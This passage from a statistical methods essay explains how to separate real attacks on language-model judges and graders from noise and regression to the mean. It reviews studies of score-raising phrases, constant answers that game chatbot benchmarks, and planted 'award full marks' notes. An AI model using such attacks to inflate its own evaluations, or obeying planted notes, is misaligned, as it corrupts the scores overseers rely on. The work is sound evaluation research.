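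Noise could produce figures like these. Suppose the noise in each of the eight scores is independent and has a standard deviation of 0.53, which gives the total a standard deviation of 1.5. The best of 50 harmless versions would then average 2.25 × 1.5 = 3.4 points above the paper's noise-free total. The real noise may be smaller, but the study has no control that would show this. Its significance test doesn't rule out noise, because it compares the highest score from a long search with the clean paper's score. A fair comparison would use an equally long search among harmless edits, or score both the winning version and the original again.

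Refusals and unreadable scores need the same rule in every arm. Suppose texts average 6 before an attack. The scorer notices the attack in half of them and refuses to give a score, and the other half gain 2 points. The result depends on how the researcher treats the refusals:

- Leaving them out gives an effect of +2.
- Counting them as no change gives +1.
- Counting them as the lowest score, 1, gives −1.5.

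Any of these rules can be right. The −1.5 matters to an author whose paper gets rejected after a refusal, while the +2 describes only the attacks that went unnoticed. The researcher should choose the rule in advance and report how many scores were missing in each arm.

Sahoo and colleagues say they count refusals and unreadable output as failed attacks. But for Gemini 2.5 Pro they report rises in the acceptance rate of 2.17, 4.35, 8.70 and 13.04 percentage points. These equal one, two, four and six papers out of 46, although the test set had 50. A few papers seem to have been left out of these rates instead of being counted as failures.

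### Did the quality stay the same?

None of these controls can be used to determine whether a higher score is deserved. Someone has to judge that by comparing the quality of the two versions without knowing which one was attacked.

Nguyen and Bagci checked numbers in papers written by AI systems. In an early audit, the auditor could read the writer's own calculation for each number. A blind repeat disagreed with 17 of the 40 errors that the early audit had reported. In about ten of those 17, the first auditor had followed a calculation of a slightly different quantity from the one in the text. Raters who can read an attacker's explanation of the edits could go wrong in the same way.

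Raters should grade the original, the neutral rewrite and the attacked version for quality, using the same rubric as the scorer. Lin and colleagues instead asked people to find the attacked papers and the altered paragraphs. This tests whether the edits are noticeable, but not whether they improve the paper, since an edit can do so without being noticed.

The check must also include enough texts. If the difference between two blind human grades has a standard deviation of 1.2 points, 50 texts give a 95% margin of error of ±1.96 × 1.2/√50 = ±0.33 points. A finding of "no significant difference in quality" would be compatible with an improvement of 0.3 points, more than half of the 0.5 points that the attack gained in the first example.

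| Control | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Second scoring of the unaltered text | Repeat noise | Wording noise |
| Neutral rewrite of matching size, by the same writer | Repeat noise, wording noise and the general effect of rewriting | Real improvements in quality |
| Random text of the same length | Effects of extra length and disruption | Effects of the attack's vocabulary |
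| The attack's words, shuffled | Effects of vocabulary | Advantage of a longer search |
| Constant answer with no content | Doubt about whether a high score is deserved | Leniency that exists without the attack |
| Independent label, or separate scores for selection and baseline | Regression to the mean from choosing low scores | Wording noise, if the new baseline is an exact repeat |
| Random assignment | Systematic differences between attacked and control texts | Chance differences |
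| Interleaved scoring | Model drift | Differences between scorers |
| Equal numbers of tries | Advantage of picking from more scores | Luck in the winning scores |
| One rule for missing scores | Differences caused by unequal handling | Dependence on the chosen rule |
| Blind human grading | Rises that better quality explains | Improvements too small for the raters to detect |

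## Which analysis separates an attack's effect from noise?

Suppose a text scores 5 and its attacked version scores 7. In the running example, this is weak evidence that the attack raised the score, because about one text in ten gains at least two points from a neutral rewrite. The gain needed for convincing evidence depends on whether the claim is about this text or about the attack in general.

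### A single text

Psychotherapists have the same problem when a patient's questionnaire score improves. Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, divide the change by the standard error of a difference, which is the standard deviation of the differences that noise alone would produce:

standard error of measurement = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

standard error of a difference = √2 × standard error of measurement

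reliable-change index = (second score − first score) / standard error of a difference.

If nothing has really changed and the noise follows a bell curve, the index falls outside ±1.96 5% of the time. In their example, a patient's score rises from 32.5 to 47.5 on a questionnaire with a standard deviation of 7.5 and a reliability of 0.80. The standard error of a difference is 4.74, so the index is 15/4.74 = 3.16, and the change counts as reliable.

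In the running example, the standard error of a difference is 1.16 points, as found earlier, so two scores must differ by at least 1.96 × 1.16 = 2.3 points to be distinguished from noise. Because scores are recorded as whole numbers, a text has to gain at least three points, and fewer than 2% of texts do so after a neutral rewrite.

Averaging more scores lowers the threshold. With ten neutral and ten attacked wordings of the text, it falls to 2.3/√10 = 0.72. Scoring one neutral and one attacked wording ten times each lowers it only to 1.64, because repeated scoring doesn't average out the noise from wording.

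The threshold for a reliable change depends heavily on the choice of reliability coefficient. Blampied (2022), in *Reliable change and the reliable change index*, describes a long dispute among psychologists over which one to use. Many use a coefficient computed from a single session, while others accept only the correlation between repeated tests. In the running example, using the reliability of exact repeats (0.84) would lower the threshold to 1.66 points, and 15% of neutral rewrites would count as reliable changes instead of 5%.

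The index doesn't correct for regression to the mean. It assumes that the expected difference is zero when nothing has changed, which is true of a text picked at random but not of one picked for its low score. A text first scored 3 has an expected second score of 3.9, so its chance of gaining more than 2.3 points from a neutral rewrite is 10%, not the 2.5% that the test allows for in that direction.

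A fairer test measures the change from the expected second score instead of the first score. (Jacobson and Truax use an equivalent formula to estimate true scores, but only for combining two questionnaires.) For the text that scored 3, the second score has to exceed 3.9 + 1.96 × 1.07 = 6.0, a gain of 3.0 points before rounding. A text that first scored 9 would need a second score above 10.2, which is beyond the top of the scale.

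For treatments with a clinical cut-off, Jacobson and Truax count a patient as recovered only if the change is reliable and the final score is beyond the cut-off. An attack study with a pass mark could apply the same rule. But measurement error alone may put a final score just beyond the cut-off. In their data on 30 couples in marital therapy, 33% had recovered by this rule. Fourteen couples had finished so close to the cut-off that measurement error might have determined which side they fell on, and leaving them unclassified reduced the figure to 20%.

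### Two groups of texts

To test whether an attack works in general, a researcher compares the average gain of attacked texts with the average gain of texts that got a neutral rewrite. Suppose the researcher assigned the texts at random, the attack has no effect, and the attacked texts happened to start out weaker, averaging 5.8 against 6.2. Because of regression to the mean, the second scores average 5.86 and 6.14. The attacked texts have gained 0.06 points and the others have lost 0.06, so the attack seems to have added 0.12 points. Comparing only the second scores produces a larger error, because the attack then seems to have lowered scores by 0.28 points.

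Baseline adjustment, also called analysis of covariance or ANCOVA, fits the equation

second score = a + b × first score + c × group,

where group is 1 for attacked texts and 0 for the others. The adjusted effect is c. In terms of averages,

c = (difference in second scores) − b × (difference in first scores).

Comparing only second scores sets b to 0, and comparing gains sets it to 1. The regression estimates b from the data. In the running example b is 0.7, so c = −0.28 − 0.7 × (−0.4) = 0, which is correct. *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* (Clifton and Clifton, 2019) shows that both simple comparisons err, in opposite directions, whenever chance makes the groups unequal.

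*Analysing controlled trials with baseline and follow up measurements* reports a medical trial whose fitted equation was 24 + 0.71 × baseline + 12.7 × group. A patient who started at 50 would be expected to reach 72.2 with the treatment and 59.5 without it.

Averaged over many random assignments, all three methods give the right answer, but adjustment is the most precise. With 100 texts per arm in the running example, the standard error is 0.21 points for second scores alone, 0.16 for gains and 0.15 for the adjusted difference. If every text has both an attacked and a neutral version, subtracting one score from the other gives a standard error of 0.12 with 100 texts.

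The equation assumes that the attack adds the same amount at every starting score. An attack that garbles the text breaks this assumption by flattening the slope (from 0.7 to 0.5 in the earlier example). Fitting a separate slope for each arm would reveal the difference. To test whether weak texts are more vulnerable, comparing these slopes is also much better than plotting gains against baseline scores, because regression to the mean affects both slopes equally. The limits of the scale can still distort the comparison.

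### Groups that differed beforehand

Adjustment can go wrong when the researcher didn't assign the texts at random. In each row of this table, the attack has no effect, and b is 0.7:

| How the groups arose | First averages (attacked, control) | Second averages (attacked, control) | Difference in gains | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment with an unlucky split | 5.80, 6.20 | 5.86, 6.14 | +0.12 | 0 |
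| Attacked texts scored below 6, control texts above | 4.80, 7.20 | 5.16, 6.84 | +0.72 | 0 |
| Attacked texts from a weak class, control texts from a strong one | 5.00, 7.00 | 5.00, 7.00 | 0 | −0.60 |

In the last row, scores regress towards each class's own lasting average. An attacked text that scored 6 was above its class average and should fall to 5.7, while a control text that scored 6 was below its class average and should rise to 6.3. Adjustment treats the two texts as alike, so the gap of 0.6 is wrongly attributed to the attack. If the researcher had attacked the strong class instead, the useless attack would seem to add 0.6 points.

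Lord's paradox comes from *A Paradox in the Interpretation of Group Comparisons* (Lord, 1967), which describes two statisticians studying the weights of male and female students at the start and end of a year of university meals. One statistician found no effect, because neither group's average changed. The other compared men and women who started at the same weight and found that the men ended the year heavier. Pearl's *Lord's Paradox Revisited* treats sex as the cause and initial weight as a step on the way to final weight, so the two statisticians are answering different causal questions.

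The right method for an attack study depends on how the groups of texts were formed, which the scores alone may not reveal. Van Breukelen (2006), in *ANCOVA versus change from baseline had more power in randomized studies*, recommends adjusting for the baseline score if texts were assigned to groups at random or by that score. For groups that already existed, comparing gains seems less biased, but Van Breukelen advises using two control groups and two baseline measurements. In the table's example, the researcher could get a second baseline by scoring a neutral rewrite of every text before the attack. The two classes would stay at 5 and 7, while the groups formed by score would already have moved towards each other.

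Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) created such a difference by accident in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, which tested whether five language models discriminate by race or gender, using job, loan and emergency-room files that differed only in the person's name. In a side test with reworded instructions, names suggesting a Black applicant appeared to lower job ratings by 0.32 points on a scale from 1 to 5. But the schedule had assigned those names to weaker files, which had averaged 2.96 under the original instructions, compared with 3.39 for the files with White names. When they estimated the effect of the rewording from the files that both groups shared, it was −0.01. They then reassigned the names so that every file had the same mix, and the estimate was +0.01.

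### Several scores per text, and several attacks

Ten scores of one text contain less information than single scores of ten texts. Treating them as independent makes the standard error too small.

*Judging a Review by its Cover* (2026) provides an example. It tested 29 automatic metrics that score the quality of peer reviews, by comparing 674 human reviews with 4,044 rewrites that kept the same content. That is six rewrites per review, and their six shifts share the noise in one original score, as in the AI-reviewer study. With equally noisy originals and rewrites, the six shifts correlate at 0.5, which inflates the variance of the average by a factor of

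1 + (6 − 1) × 0.5 = 3.5.

The 4,044 pairs would therefore provide only as much information as about 1,155 independent pairs, and the standard error would be nearly twice as large. (The paper reports 4,044 pairs for every metric, but its p-values imply only about 950 for most of them.) The biggest shifts would still be significant by a wide margin after this correction. The weakest significant result, with a p-value of 0.0006 against a threshold of 0.0017, would lose significance if the standard error were just 10% larger.

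The simplest remedy is to average each text's shifts and analyse one number per text. Standard errors clustered by text also work, and suit studies in which some texts have more scores than others.

When many attacks are tested, some will probably appear to work by chance. If 15 useless attacks are each tested on four scorers, an average of three of the 60 tests will be significant at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 95%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/60 = 0.0008. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It ranks the p-values from lowest to highest, compares the lowest with 0.05/60, the next with 2 × 0.05/60 and so on, and accepts every result up to the last one that passes. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results to 5%.

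Vohra and Ravikiran applied the Benjamini–Hochberg method to 36 planned comparisons, and none remained significant. In one comparison, loan ratings for Black names rose by 0.045 points, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.074. That interval implies a p-value between 0.002 and 0.003, which would look convincing alone, but the lowest of 36 p-values has to be below 0.0014.

### Permutation tests

A permutation test gives a p-value without assuming the data follow a bell curve. If the attack has no more effect than a neutral rewrite, swapping the labels "attacked" and "neutral" should make no systematic difference.

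Suppose eight texts each have an attacked and a neutral version, and the score differences (attacked minus neutral) are 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and −1, which total 5. Swapping a text's labels reverses the sign of its difference, so if the attack has no effect, the six nonzero differences have 2⁶ = 64 equally likely combinations of signs. The total is at least 5 in six of them: the one where all six differences are positive and the five where a single 1 is negative. The p-value is 6/64 = 0.09, or 0.19 if a fall of the same size would also have counted as an effect. An average gain of 0.63 points on eight texts is therefore weak evidence.

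When the attacked and unattacked texts are separate groups, the researcher shuffles the "attacked" label among the texts and recalculates the adjusted difference each time. If a text has several scores, they must all keep the same label. The shuffles should also follow the original assignment, so if the researcher randomised separately within weak, average and strong texts, the researcher should shuffle labels only within each of those categories.

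The meaning of a permutation test's result depends on the statistic. Cacioli's shuffles, for example, tested only whether improvements outnumbered deteriorations. A permutation test also can't show what caused a difference. Near the bottom of the scale, an attack that only makes the scorer noisier raises the average recorded score, and the test may correctly detect that increase.

### Simulating a world without an attack effect

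Many published studies have no neutral rewrites to compare with. An analyst can still simulate such a study with realistic noise, the same scale limits and the same selection of texts, but no attack effect, and see how often the reported result appears.

For the running example, the simulation draws a lasting score for each text, adds fresh noise for each of two scorings, then rounds the scores and limits them to between 1 and 10. Suppose a study attacks 40 texts that first scored 4 or lower and reports an average gain of 1.0 point. In the simulation, where the attack has no effect, such texts still gain 0.77 points on average, and 95% of studies find a gain between about 0.4 and 1.1. About one study in ten would report a gain of at least 1.0, even though testing the 1.0-point gain against zero gives a p-value below 0.00001.

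*What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (Topaz and Bahl, 2026) applies this approach to a public dispute. An economics professor at Brown University set a take-home midterm and then a supervised final. Among the 59 students who finished the course, the average fell from 95.7 out of 100 to 48.8. The professor attributed the drop to unauthorised AI use on the midterm. Others suggested anxiety, a harder final, the ceiling at 100 and regression to the mean.

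A harder exam could lower the average by any amount, so the fall alone doesn't show what caused it. Topaz and Bahl instead examined the correlation between students' two scores, which was only 0.06. The changes in individual students' scores had a standard deviation of 22.8 points.

In the simulation, every student had a stable ability (standard deviation 12 points) and fresh noise on each exam (standard deviation 7). Scores stopped at 0 and 100, so the simulated classes had a ceiling and regression to the mean. All students had the same advantage on the midterm and the same disadvantages on the final. Because 27 of the real class's 86 original students left before the final, the simulation also removed 27 high scorers or high-ability students. The average correlation was 0.59, and none of the 2,000 simulated classes had a correlation as low or changes as varied as the real class's.

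Topaz and Bahl then made the test more favourable to the innocent explanations. They adjusted ability and difficulty until the simulated classes matched both real averages, and tried larger amounts of noise. With the same spread of ability, no simulated class matched the real one on both measures until the noise reached 16 points, which would give the exams a reliability of only 0.36. Even with 20 points of noise, at most 16% matched.

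Noise, the ceiling and regression to the mean are therefore poor explanations, unless the exams measured very little. But the simulation doesn't show that students used AI. A final that tested different material would also break the link between the scores, as Topaz and Bahl point out.

The result is reliable only if the simulated scores resemble the real ones. At the original noise level, when the simulated average matched the real class's, about 52% of the simulated midterms were perfect, compared with 39% of the real ones. Attack researchers should likewise compare simulated scores with real scores on unattacked texts, checking both the spread and the share at each score. If the scorer uses only some of the available values, an ordered-response model can supply realistic cut points. For success-or-failure verdicts, the simulation must also include the scorer's false positive rate.

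### Why "not significant" does not mean robust

Suppose an attack really adds 0.5 points, and a study tests it on 20 texts against 20 neutral rewrites. The adjusted difference has a standard error of 0.34, so the study has about a 30% chance of finding a significant effect.

A permutation test had found no significant link between the students' two scores (p = 0.65). Topaz and Bahl then ran the test on simulated classes in which they had set the strength of the link. It detected a correlation of 0.5 in 93% of classes, but a correlation of 0.2 in only 23%, where both figures are the correlations before the ceiling weakens them. The real result is therefore good evidence against a strong link but little evidence against a weak one.

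To show that a scorer is robust, a researcher needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect is smaller than a margin chosen in advance. The usual version uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out an effect above the margin and one to rule out an effect below minus the margin. At the 5% level, the scorer passes if the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies between these limits.

The margin should be the smallest effect that matters in practice. In the running example, an attack that adds 0.25 points to every text raises the share that pass from 63% to 69%. If the margin is 0.25 points, the study needs about 315 texts per arm for an 80% chance of showing that the effect of a useless attack is smaller than that. Detecting a real effect of 0.5 points with the same probability takes only about 72 texts per arm.

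*Judging a Review by its Cover* used both kinds of test. Rewriting significantly changed the scores of 23 of the 29 metrics, and only seven metrics passed the equivalence test. One metric is in both groups because its shift was real but tiny.

However, the paper set each metric's margin at 0.2 standard deviations of the score shifts, so a noisier metric gets a wider margin. For example, one metric scored from 0 to 1 shifted by 0.051 and came close to passing, with a p-value of 0.004 against the threshold of 0.0017. Another metric on the same scale shifted by 0.048 and had a p-value of 1.000. The first was three times as noisy, so its margin was 0.090, while the second's was 0.030. By this rule, a metric that returned random numbers would pass if the study were large enough, a problem that a margin set in points avoids.

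Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins from an earlier study of charitable aid, which had found that language models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. For ratings, the margin was that study's effect of 0.090 points. In job applications the effect was 0.047 points, with a 90% interval that reached 0.084 at its upper end, so they could rule out an effect as large as the earlier study's.

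For rankings, the margin was 0.067 positions, and the first sample was too small to exclude an effect of that size. After seeing that result, Vohra and Ravikiran added 600 ranking tasks to the original 150, which ruled out a penalty larger than 0.052 positions in hiring. The smallest effects the study could reliably detect were 0.132 positions for loans and 0.232 for emergency care. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that the study could miss an effect the size of the margin in those two areas.

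They also planted effects of known size in the emergency-care rankings to see whether their analysis would find them. It estimated a planted effect of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the interval for the smaller effect included zero. An attack researcher can do the same by adding a known amount to some of the neutral scores. If the analysis can't recover an effect as large as the margin, a null result from it isn't evidence of robustness.

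### A complete analysis of an invented data set

The data in this example are invented. A researcher takes 160 texts that first scored 5 or lower, attacks a random 80 of them, and gives the other 80, the controls, neutral rewrites of matching size. The scorer marks each new version once. The average score rises from 4.30 to 5.40 for the attacked texts and from 4.50 to 5.00 for the controls. The fitted slope on the first score is 0.70.

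| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gain | 5.40 − 4.30 | 1.10 |
| Control gain | 5.00 − 4.50 | 0.50 |
| Difference in gains | 1.10 − 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Adjusted difference | (5.40 − 5.00) − 0.70 × (4.30 − 4.50) | 0.54 |
| 95% interval | 0.54 ± 0.36 | 0.18 to 0.90 |

The 95% interval for the raw gain, 0.84 to 1.36, doesn't include the adjusted estimate of 0.54. About half of the raw gain would have happened without the attack. The control gain of 0.50 is close to the 0.52 that a simulation without any attack effect predicts for texts selected in this way, so the assumed noise seems about right.

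Shuffling the labels gives a p-value of 0.003. This is significant if the attack was one of four that the researcher had planned to test, since the Bonferroni threshold is then 0.0125, but not if it was the best of twenty, which lowers the threshold to 0.0025.

Nine attacked texts and three controls gained at least three points, enough to count as a reliable change. These counts ignore smaller gains, so the difference between them is not significant, even though the difference in averages is. About three of the nine attacked texts would probably have gained as much from a neutral rewrite, so nine overstates the number of texts on which the attack worked.

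The 90% interval runs from 0.24 to 0.84, so with a margin of 0.25 points, the researcher can't call the scorer robust, but also can't be certain that the effect exceeds the margin. If the researcher planned only four tests, the data support the conclusion that the attack raises this scorer's marks for initially failed texts more than a neutral rewrite does, probably by 0.2 to 0.9 points more. Blind graders would still have to judge whether the attack improved the texts.

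## Which reported attacks are too large to be artefacts?

The attack in the invented data set added about half a point, and it took a control group to separate that from noise. Some published attacks moved scores so far, and in such a distinctive pattern, that artefacts can't explain them even without a neutral rewrite for comparison. In the running example, the two patterns would look like this:

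| | Noise only (neutral rewrite) | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the whole batch | Stays at 6 | Rises towards 10 |
| Texts first scored 3 | Rise to 3.9 on average | Rise towards 10 |
| Texts first scored 9 | Fall to 8.1 on average | Rise towards 10 |
| Correlation with the original scores | 0.7 | Close to 0 |
| New texts | No gain on average | The same gain |

Other artefacts can reproduce parts of the right-hand column, but none produces all of it. Garbling a text weakens the correlation, but it pulls scores towards 6, not 10. Extra noise at the bottom of the scale raises the average only slightly. Keeping the best of ten neutral rewrites raises even the high scores: a text first scored 9 ends at about 9.4 on average. That gain disappears when the researcher applies a single fresh rewrite to new texts.

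A weaker attack can be real without showing this pattern. For example, an attack that adds 0.5 points to every text leaves the correlation at 0.7, and detecting it requires a control.

### A phrase that worked on new texts

The first study of attacks on general-purpose language-model judges passes most of these tests. In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) searched for four-word phrases that would raise the score of any text they were added to. The scorer was FlanT5-xl, a small language model that rated machine-written summaries and chat replies from 1 to 5. The search used 20% of the source passages and conversations, and the test used the other 80%.

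| What the scorer rated | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Chat replies, overall quality | 2.93 | 4.63 |
| Chat replies, continuity | 3.02 | 4.32 |
| Summaries, overall quality | 3.73 | 4.74 |
| Summaries, consistency | 3.88 | 4.35 |

These averages cover texts of all qualities, so regression to the mean doesn't bias them. If the attack had only made the scorer default to the middle of the scale, the summaries' scores would have fallen, because they started above 3. The gain was measured on passages that the search never used, so luck during the search can't explain it.

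The rankings are even harder to explain as an artefact. The researchers attacked each summary in turn and ranked it against the unaltered summaries of the same passage. With 16 summaries per passage, a phrase with no effect would leave the average rank at 8.5. Instead, nearly every attacked summary ranked first, so even poor summaries must have reached the top.

The study reports no control with four random words. This hardly matters for the results above, but it does matter for the test in which FlanT5-xl compared two texts instead of scoring one. There, the phrases raised the attacked text's average chance of winning from 50% to between 51.3% and 57.1%, and harmless extra words might account for an increase of 1.3 points.

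FlanT5-xl was also a poor judge before the attack. Its overall scores had rank correlations with human ratings of only 0.25 for summaries and 0.36 for chat replies. Raina and colleagues also tried the phrases on Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3.5, and the phrases worked well on chat replies but had mixed success on summaries. The study shows that a scorer can have this weakness, but all of these models are now old, so we can't infer from it how common the weakness is today.

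### The same answer to every question

Giving the same answer to every question separates score from content most clearly, because it removes differences in quality from the experiment. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) did this on three chatbot benchmarks, with a text that answered none of the questions but was tailored to each benchmark's format. A version of GPT-4 judged the answers.

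| Benchmark | Questions | Measure | Constant answer | Best verified chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 | Win rate, adjusted for length | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 500 | Win rate | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench | 80 | Score from 1 to 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

This attack has no baseline score that could regress. The researchers tuned part of the text by random search, but they used at most ten questions from a different data set, so the tuning did not involve the benchmark questions. Constant answers containing only self-praise or a request to be chosen served as a control, and they won less than 1% of the comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0. The successful text had a structure that confused the judge about which part of its input was the answer.

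Part of the constant answer's 86.5% win rate is an artefact. AlpacaEval adjusts win rates for length because judges tend to prefer longer answers. The constant answer was short, so the adjustment raised its win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%. Before the random search, the adjustment had added more, raising the win rate from 59.5% to 76.8%. The unadjusted 76.9% is still far higher than noise could produce for an answer with no content.

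### Automatic graders and judges in 2026

Results from newer experiments vary widely between scorers. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, borrowed the constant-answer method to test Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, as a grader of short science answers. They replaced the students' answers with empty phrases, self-praise or text that mimicked a scoring format. The grader rejected over 90% of the answers of each type.

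A single vague word got full or partial credit 9.6% of the time, while a self-praising text did so less than 5% of the time. The credit for self-praise is therefore no evidence that praise works, since an answer that made no attempt at manipulation did better. In one case, the grader credited the one-word answer with an explanation that the student had never given. (The paper gives the group size as 1,000 in one place and 500 in another, but that only changes the margin of error on the 9.6% from about 1.8 points to 2.6.)

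Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*. They had GPT-4.1 mark 100 randomly chosen essays from a national trial exam in Estonia, on a scale from 0 to 27, and then added one sentence telling the grader to award full marks. Every essay gained at least 2 points, with an average gain of 6.43 and a maximum of 16.

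Regression to the mean would have lowered some of the scores in a random sample. If noise is equally likely to raise or lower a score, the chance that all 100 rise is less than one in 10³⁰. The average gain is also large, given that GPT-4.1 gave the whole year group an average of about 17.8, which leaves about 9 points to gain. Karjus and colleagues did not score the unaltered essays a second time or test a harmless added sentence, but it is hard to imagine a harmless sentence that adds at least 2 points to every essay. They did not protect the grader against such instructions, and they describe the test as a small investigation, not a systematic one.

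Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important You should give me full credits!*, tested five graders on 30 questions, with 100 student answers to each. They used three kinds of attack: some written by hand, some refined automatically using a grader's scores, and some consisting of many fake examples of generous grading. The average success rate was 56.9%.

That average is hard to interpret, because any rise over a single original score counted as a success and there was no neutral control. By the same rule, a neutral rewrite succeeds on 34% of texts in the running example. The results for individual graders are more informative:

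- **Llama-3.1-8B:** The handwritten attacks raised the score of every answer. The average rise was between 40% and 83% of the scale, depending on the set of questions. A rise of 83% is possible only if the original scores averaged at most 17% of the scale, so regression to the mean may have helped a little, but it could not have taken the scores almost to the top.
- **Claude Sonnet 4.6:** The handwritten and refined attacks each succeeded on fewer than 10% of answers in every set, which noise could easily produce. The fake examples were different. Even with a warning in the grader's instructions, they raised 40% of the scores, and the average rose by 12% of the scale. With the same warning, the handwritten attacks raised only 3% of the scores, and the average fell slightly.

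The handwritten attacks serve as a rough control for Claude. If noise had caused the 40%, it should also have raised far more than 3% of the scores in the handwritten condition.

The most recent comparison covers stronger models. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, had judges choose the better of two answers, then inserted a note addressed to the evaluator into the wrong answer. The note reversed 2.3% of correct verdicts for Claude Haiku 5.5 and for GPT-5.6 without reasoning, 1.1% for GPT-5.6 with reasoning, and 0.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. It reversed 77.3% for the small model Qwen3.5-4B, and between 0% and 49% for fourteen "decision models", which return probabilities without writing any text.

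This measure starts from correct verdicts and counts any change as a success for the attack, so noise alone gives a rate above zero. Subramanian sent 50 requests repeatedly to five of the decision models and got the same verdict 96% to 100% of the time. If the other judges are about as consistent, noise could account for success rates of 0.4% to 2.3%, but rates of 49% and 77% are clearly too large for that.

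A judge that resists a planted note may still change its verdict when challenged. *Jagged Judges* (2026) tested nine frontier models on 14 judging tasks. Fixed objections to a verdict changed it 25% to 71% of the time, and a language model instructed to persuade the judge succeeded 62% to 91% of the time. The changes almost always lowered overall accuracy.

Noise could still explain the loss of accuracy. If a judge is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and a random quarter of its verdicts flip, its accuracy falls to 65%. It is better to compare the attack's effect with how often the verdicts change when the judge is asked the same question again. *Jagged Judges* treats these changes as a separate dimension.

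### The baseline in AdvJudge-Zero

Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, searched for short strings that make a judge accept a wrong answer. In one experiment, they used a 70-billion-parameter scoring model to rate 100 answers that the benchmark RewardBench labels as the worse of two. After they inserted the strings, the share of answers scored 4 or 5 on a 1-to-5 scale rose from 37.7% to 80.9%.

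Selection can't have built in a rise, because the label came from the benchmark and not from the scorer under attack.

But the baseline percentages can't come from 100 answers, because none of them is a whole number. They fit 53 answers exactly:

| Score | Reported share | Count out of 53 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.2% | 16 |
| 2 | 18.9% | 10 |
| 3 | 13.2% | 7 |
| 4 | 28.3% | 15 |
| 5 | 9.4% | 5 |

The reported average of 2.68 fits these counts too. The other 47 answers may have produced no readable score, or the researchers may have used a smaller set than they state. If 47 scores are missing, the true baseline for the 100 answers could be anywhere from 20% to 67%, depending on how many of the missing answers this scorer would have given a 4 or 5.

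The 80.9% success rate under attack is the average of six rates, one for the best string at each of six lengths. One of these rates is 74.1%, which again can't be a share of 100 answers, or of 53. Each rate equals 20 divided by the number of strings listed as tested at that length, such as 20/27 or 20/31. In four of the six rows, more strings are listed as working than as tested, so at least one column must have the wrong label.

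Picking the best string also inflates the result, though probably not by enough to explain it. Suppose 25 useless strings each act like a fresh scoring of 100 answers, with a true rate of 37.7%. The best of them would reach about 47% on average, or about 57% with only 25 answers per string. The strings therefore probably did raise the scores, but the published numbers are not enough to establish an increase of 43 percentage points.

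Other experiments in the same paper provide better evidence. When Li and colleagues appended strings to wrong solutions to mathematics and other problems, the acceptance rate reached 58.1% with one specialised judge and 27.5% with Llama-3.2-3B. It was at most 23% with the general-purpose Qwen and Gemma judges, and zero with two judges trained for this kind of checking. Without a string, the judges accepted 0% to 2% of the wrong solutions. However, Li and colleagues tried hundreds of strings on each judge and appear to have counted a solution as accepted if any string worked. A fair control would test the same number of harmless additions.

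The clearest result needs no such correction, because it comes from one string tried once per problem. The judge Qwen3-30B accepted a single ordinary word in place of the whole answer for 50% to 87% of the problems, depending on the data set, even though the word contained no solution.

### Effects of a few tenths of a point

Most changes to a text have much smaller effects, so artefacts matter when measuring them. The study of spelling errors described earlier, *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?*, tested several other changes on 545 student answers, scored from 1 to 5. The effect size in the last column is the score shift divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

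| Change | Average score | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | |
| Added sentence naming the skill tested | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| Added summary of the scenario | 3.12 | +0.01 |
| Added formulaic sentence about being respectful | 3.28 | +0.16 |
| Whole answer repeated | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Random errors in 10% of the characters | 3.21 | +0.09 |
| Answer moved to a question about another skill | 1.69 | −1.33 |

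Random errors in a tenth of an answer's characters appear to raise its score, although nobody would expect them to improve the answer. The 95% interval for the effect (0.01 to 0.18) excludes zero, but the study tried ten error rates, so one odd result isn't surprising. This is a reason for caution about the formulaic sentence, whose effect is less than twice as large.

That sentence probably did raise the scores. The first two additions also made the answers longer, without changing the scores, and an error in the original scores would have affected every comparison. It is less clear that the rise was undeserved, because the sentence describes a way of handling the situation, which is what the test asks for.

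Selecting answers by their first scores could easily produce a shift of this size. The researchers sampled evenly across the scorer's first scores, so the sample included many extreme scores. If repeated scores correlated at 0.9 and averaged 3.11, an answer first scored 1.5 would gain 0.16 points on average when rescored, about as much as the formulaic sentence added. The sample contains both high and low scores, which limits the bias in the average, but a study of weak answers alone could have reported twice the real effect.

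Small effects also depend on whether a supposedly neutral change preserves the answer's meaning. Deng and colleagues found that swapping words for synonyms reduced their grader's accuracy more than any other rewording. But in one of their examples, the automatic swap replaced "motor" with "alarm", so the grader was right to mark the new answer wrong.

These effects also do not carry over from older scorers. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* cites an earlier study in which repeating the whole answer raised scores by 0.93 points on a scale from 1 to 6. With the newer system, the same change lowered scores.

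### Working attacks that look harmless

Artefacts can also hide an attack that works. Suppose an attack really adds 0.5 points, and a researcher in the running example tests it on the texts that first scored above 7. Those texts averaged 7.90, and a neutral rewrite would lower their average to 7.33. After the attack, the average is 7.83, so the attack seems to lower scores by 0.07 points. Without a control, the researcher would conclude that the attack does nothing.

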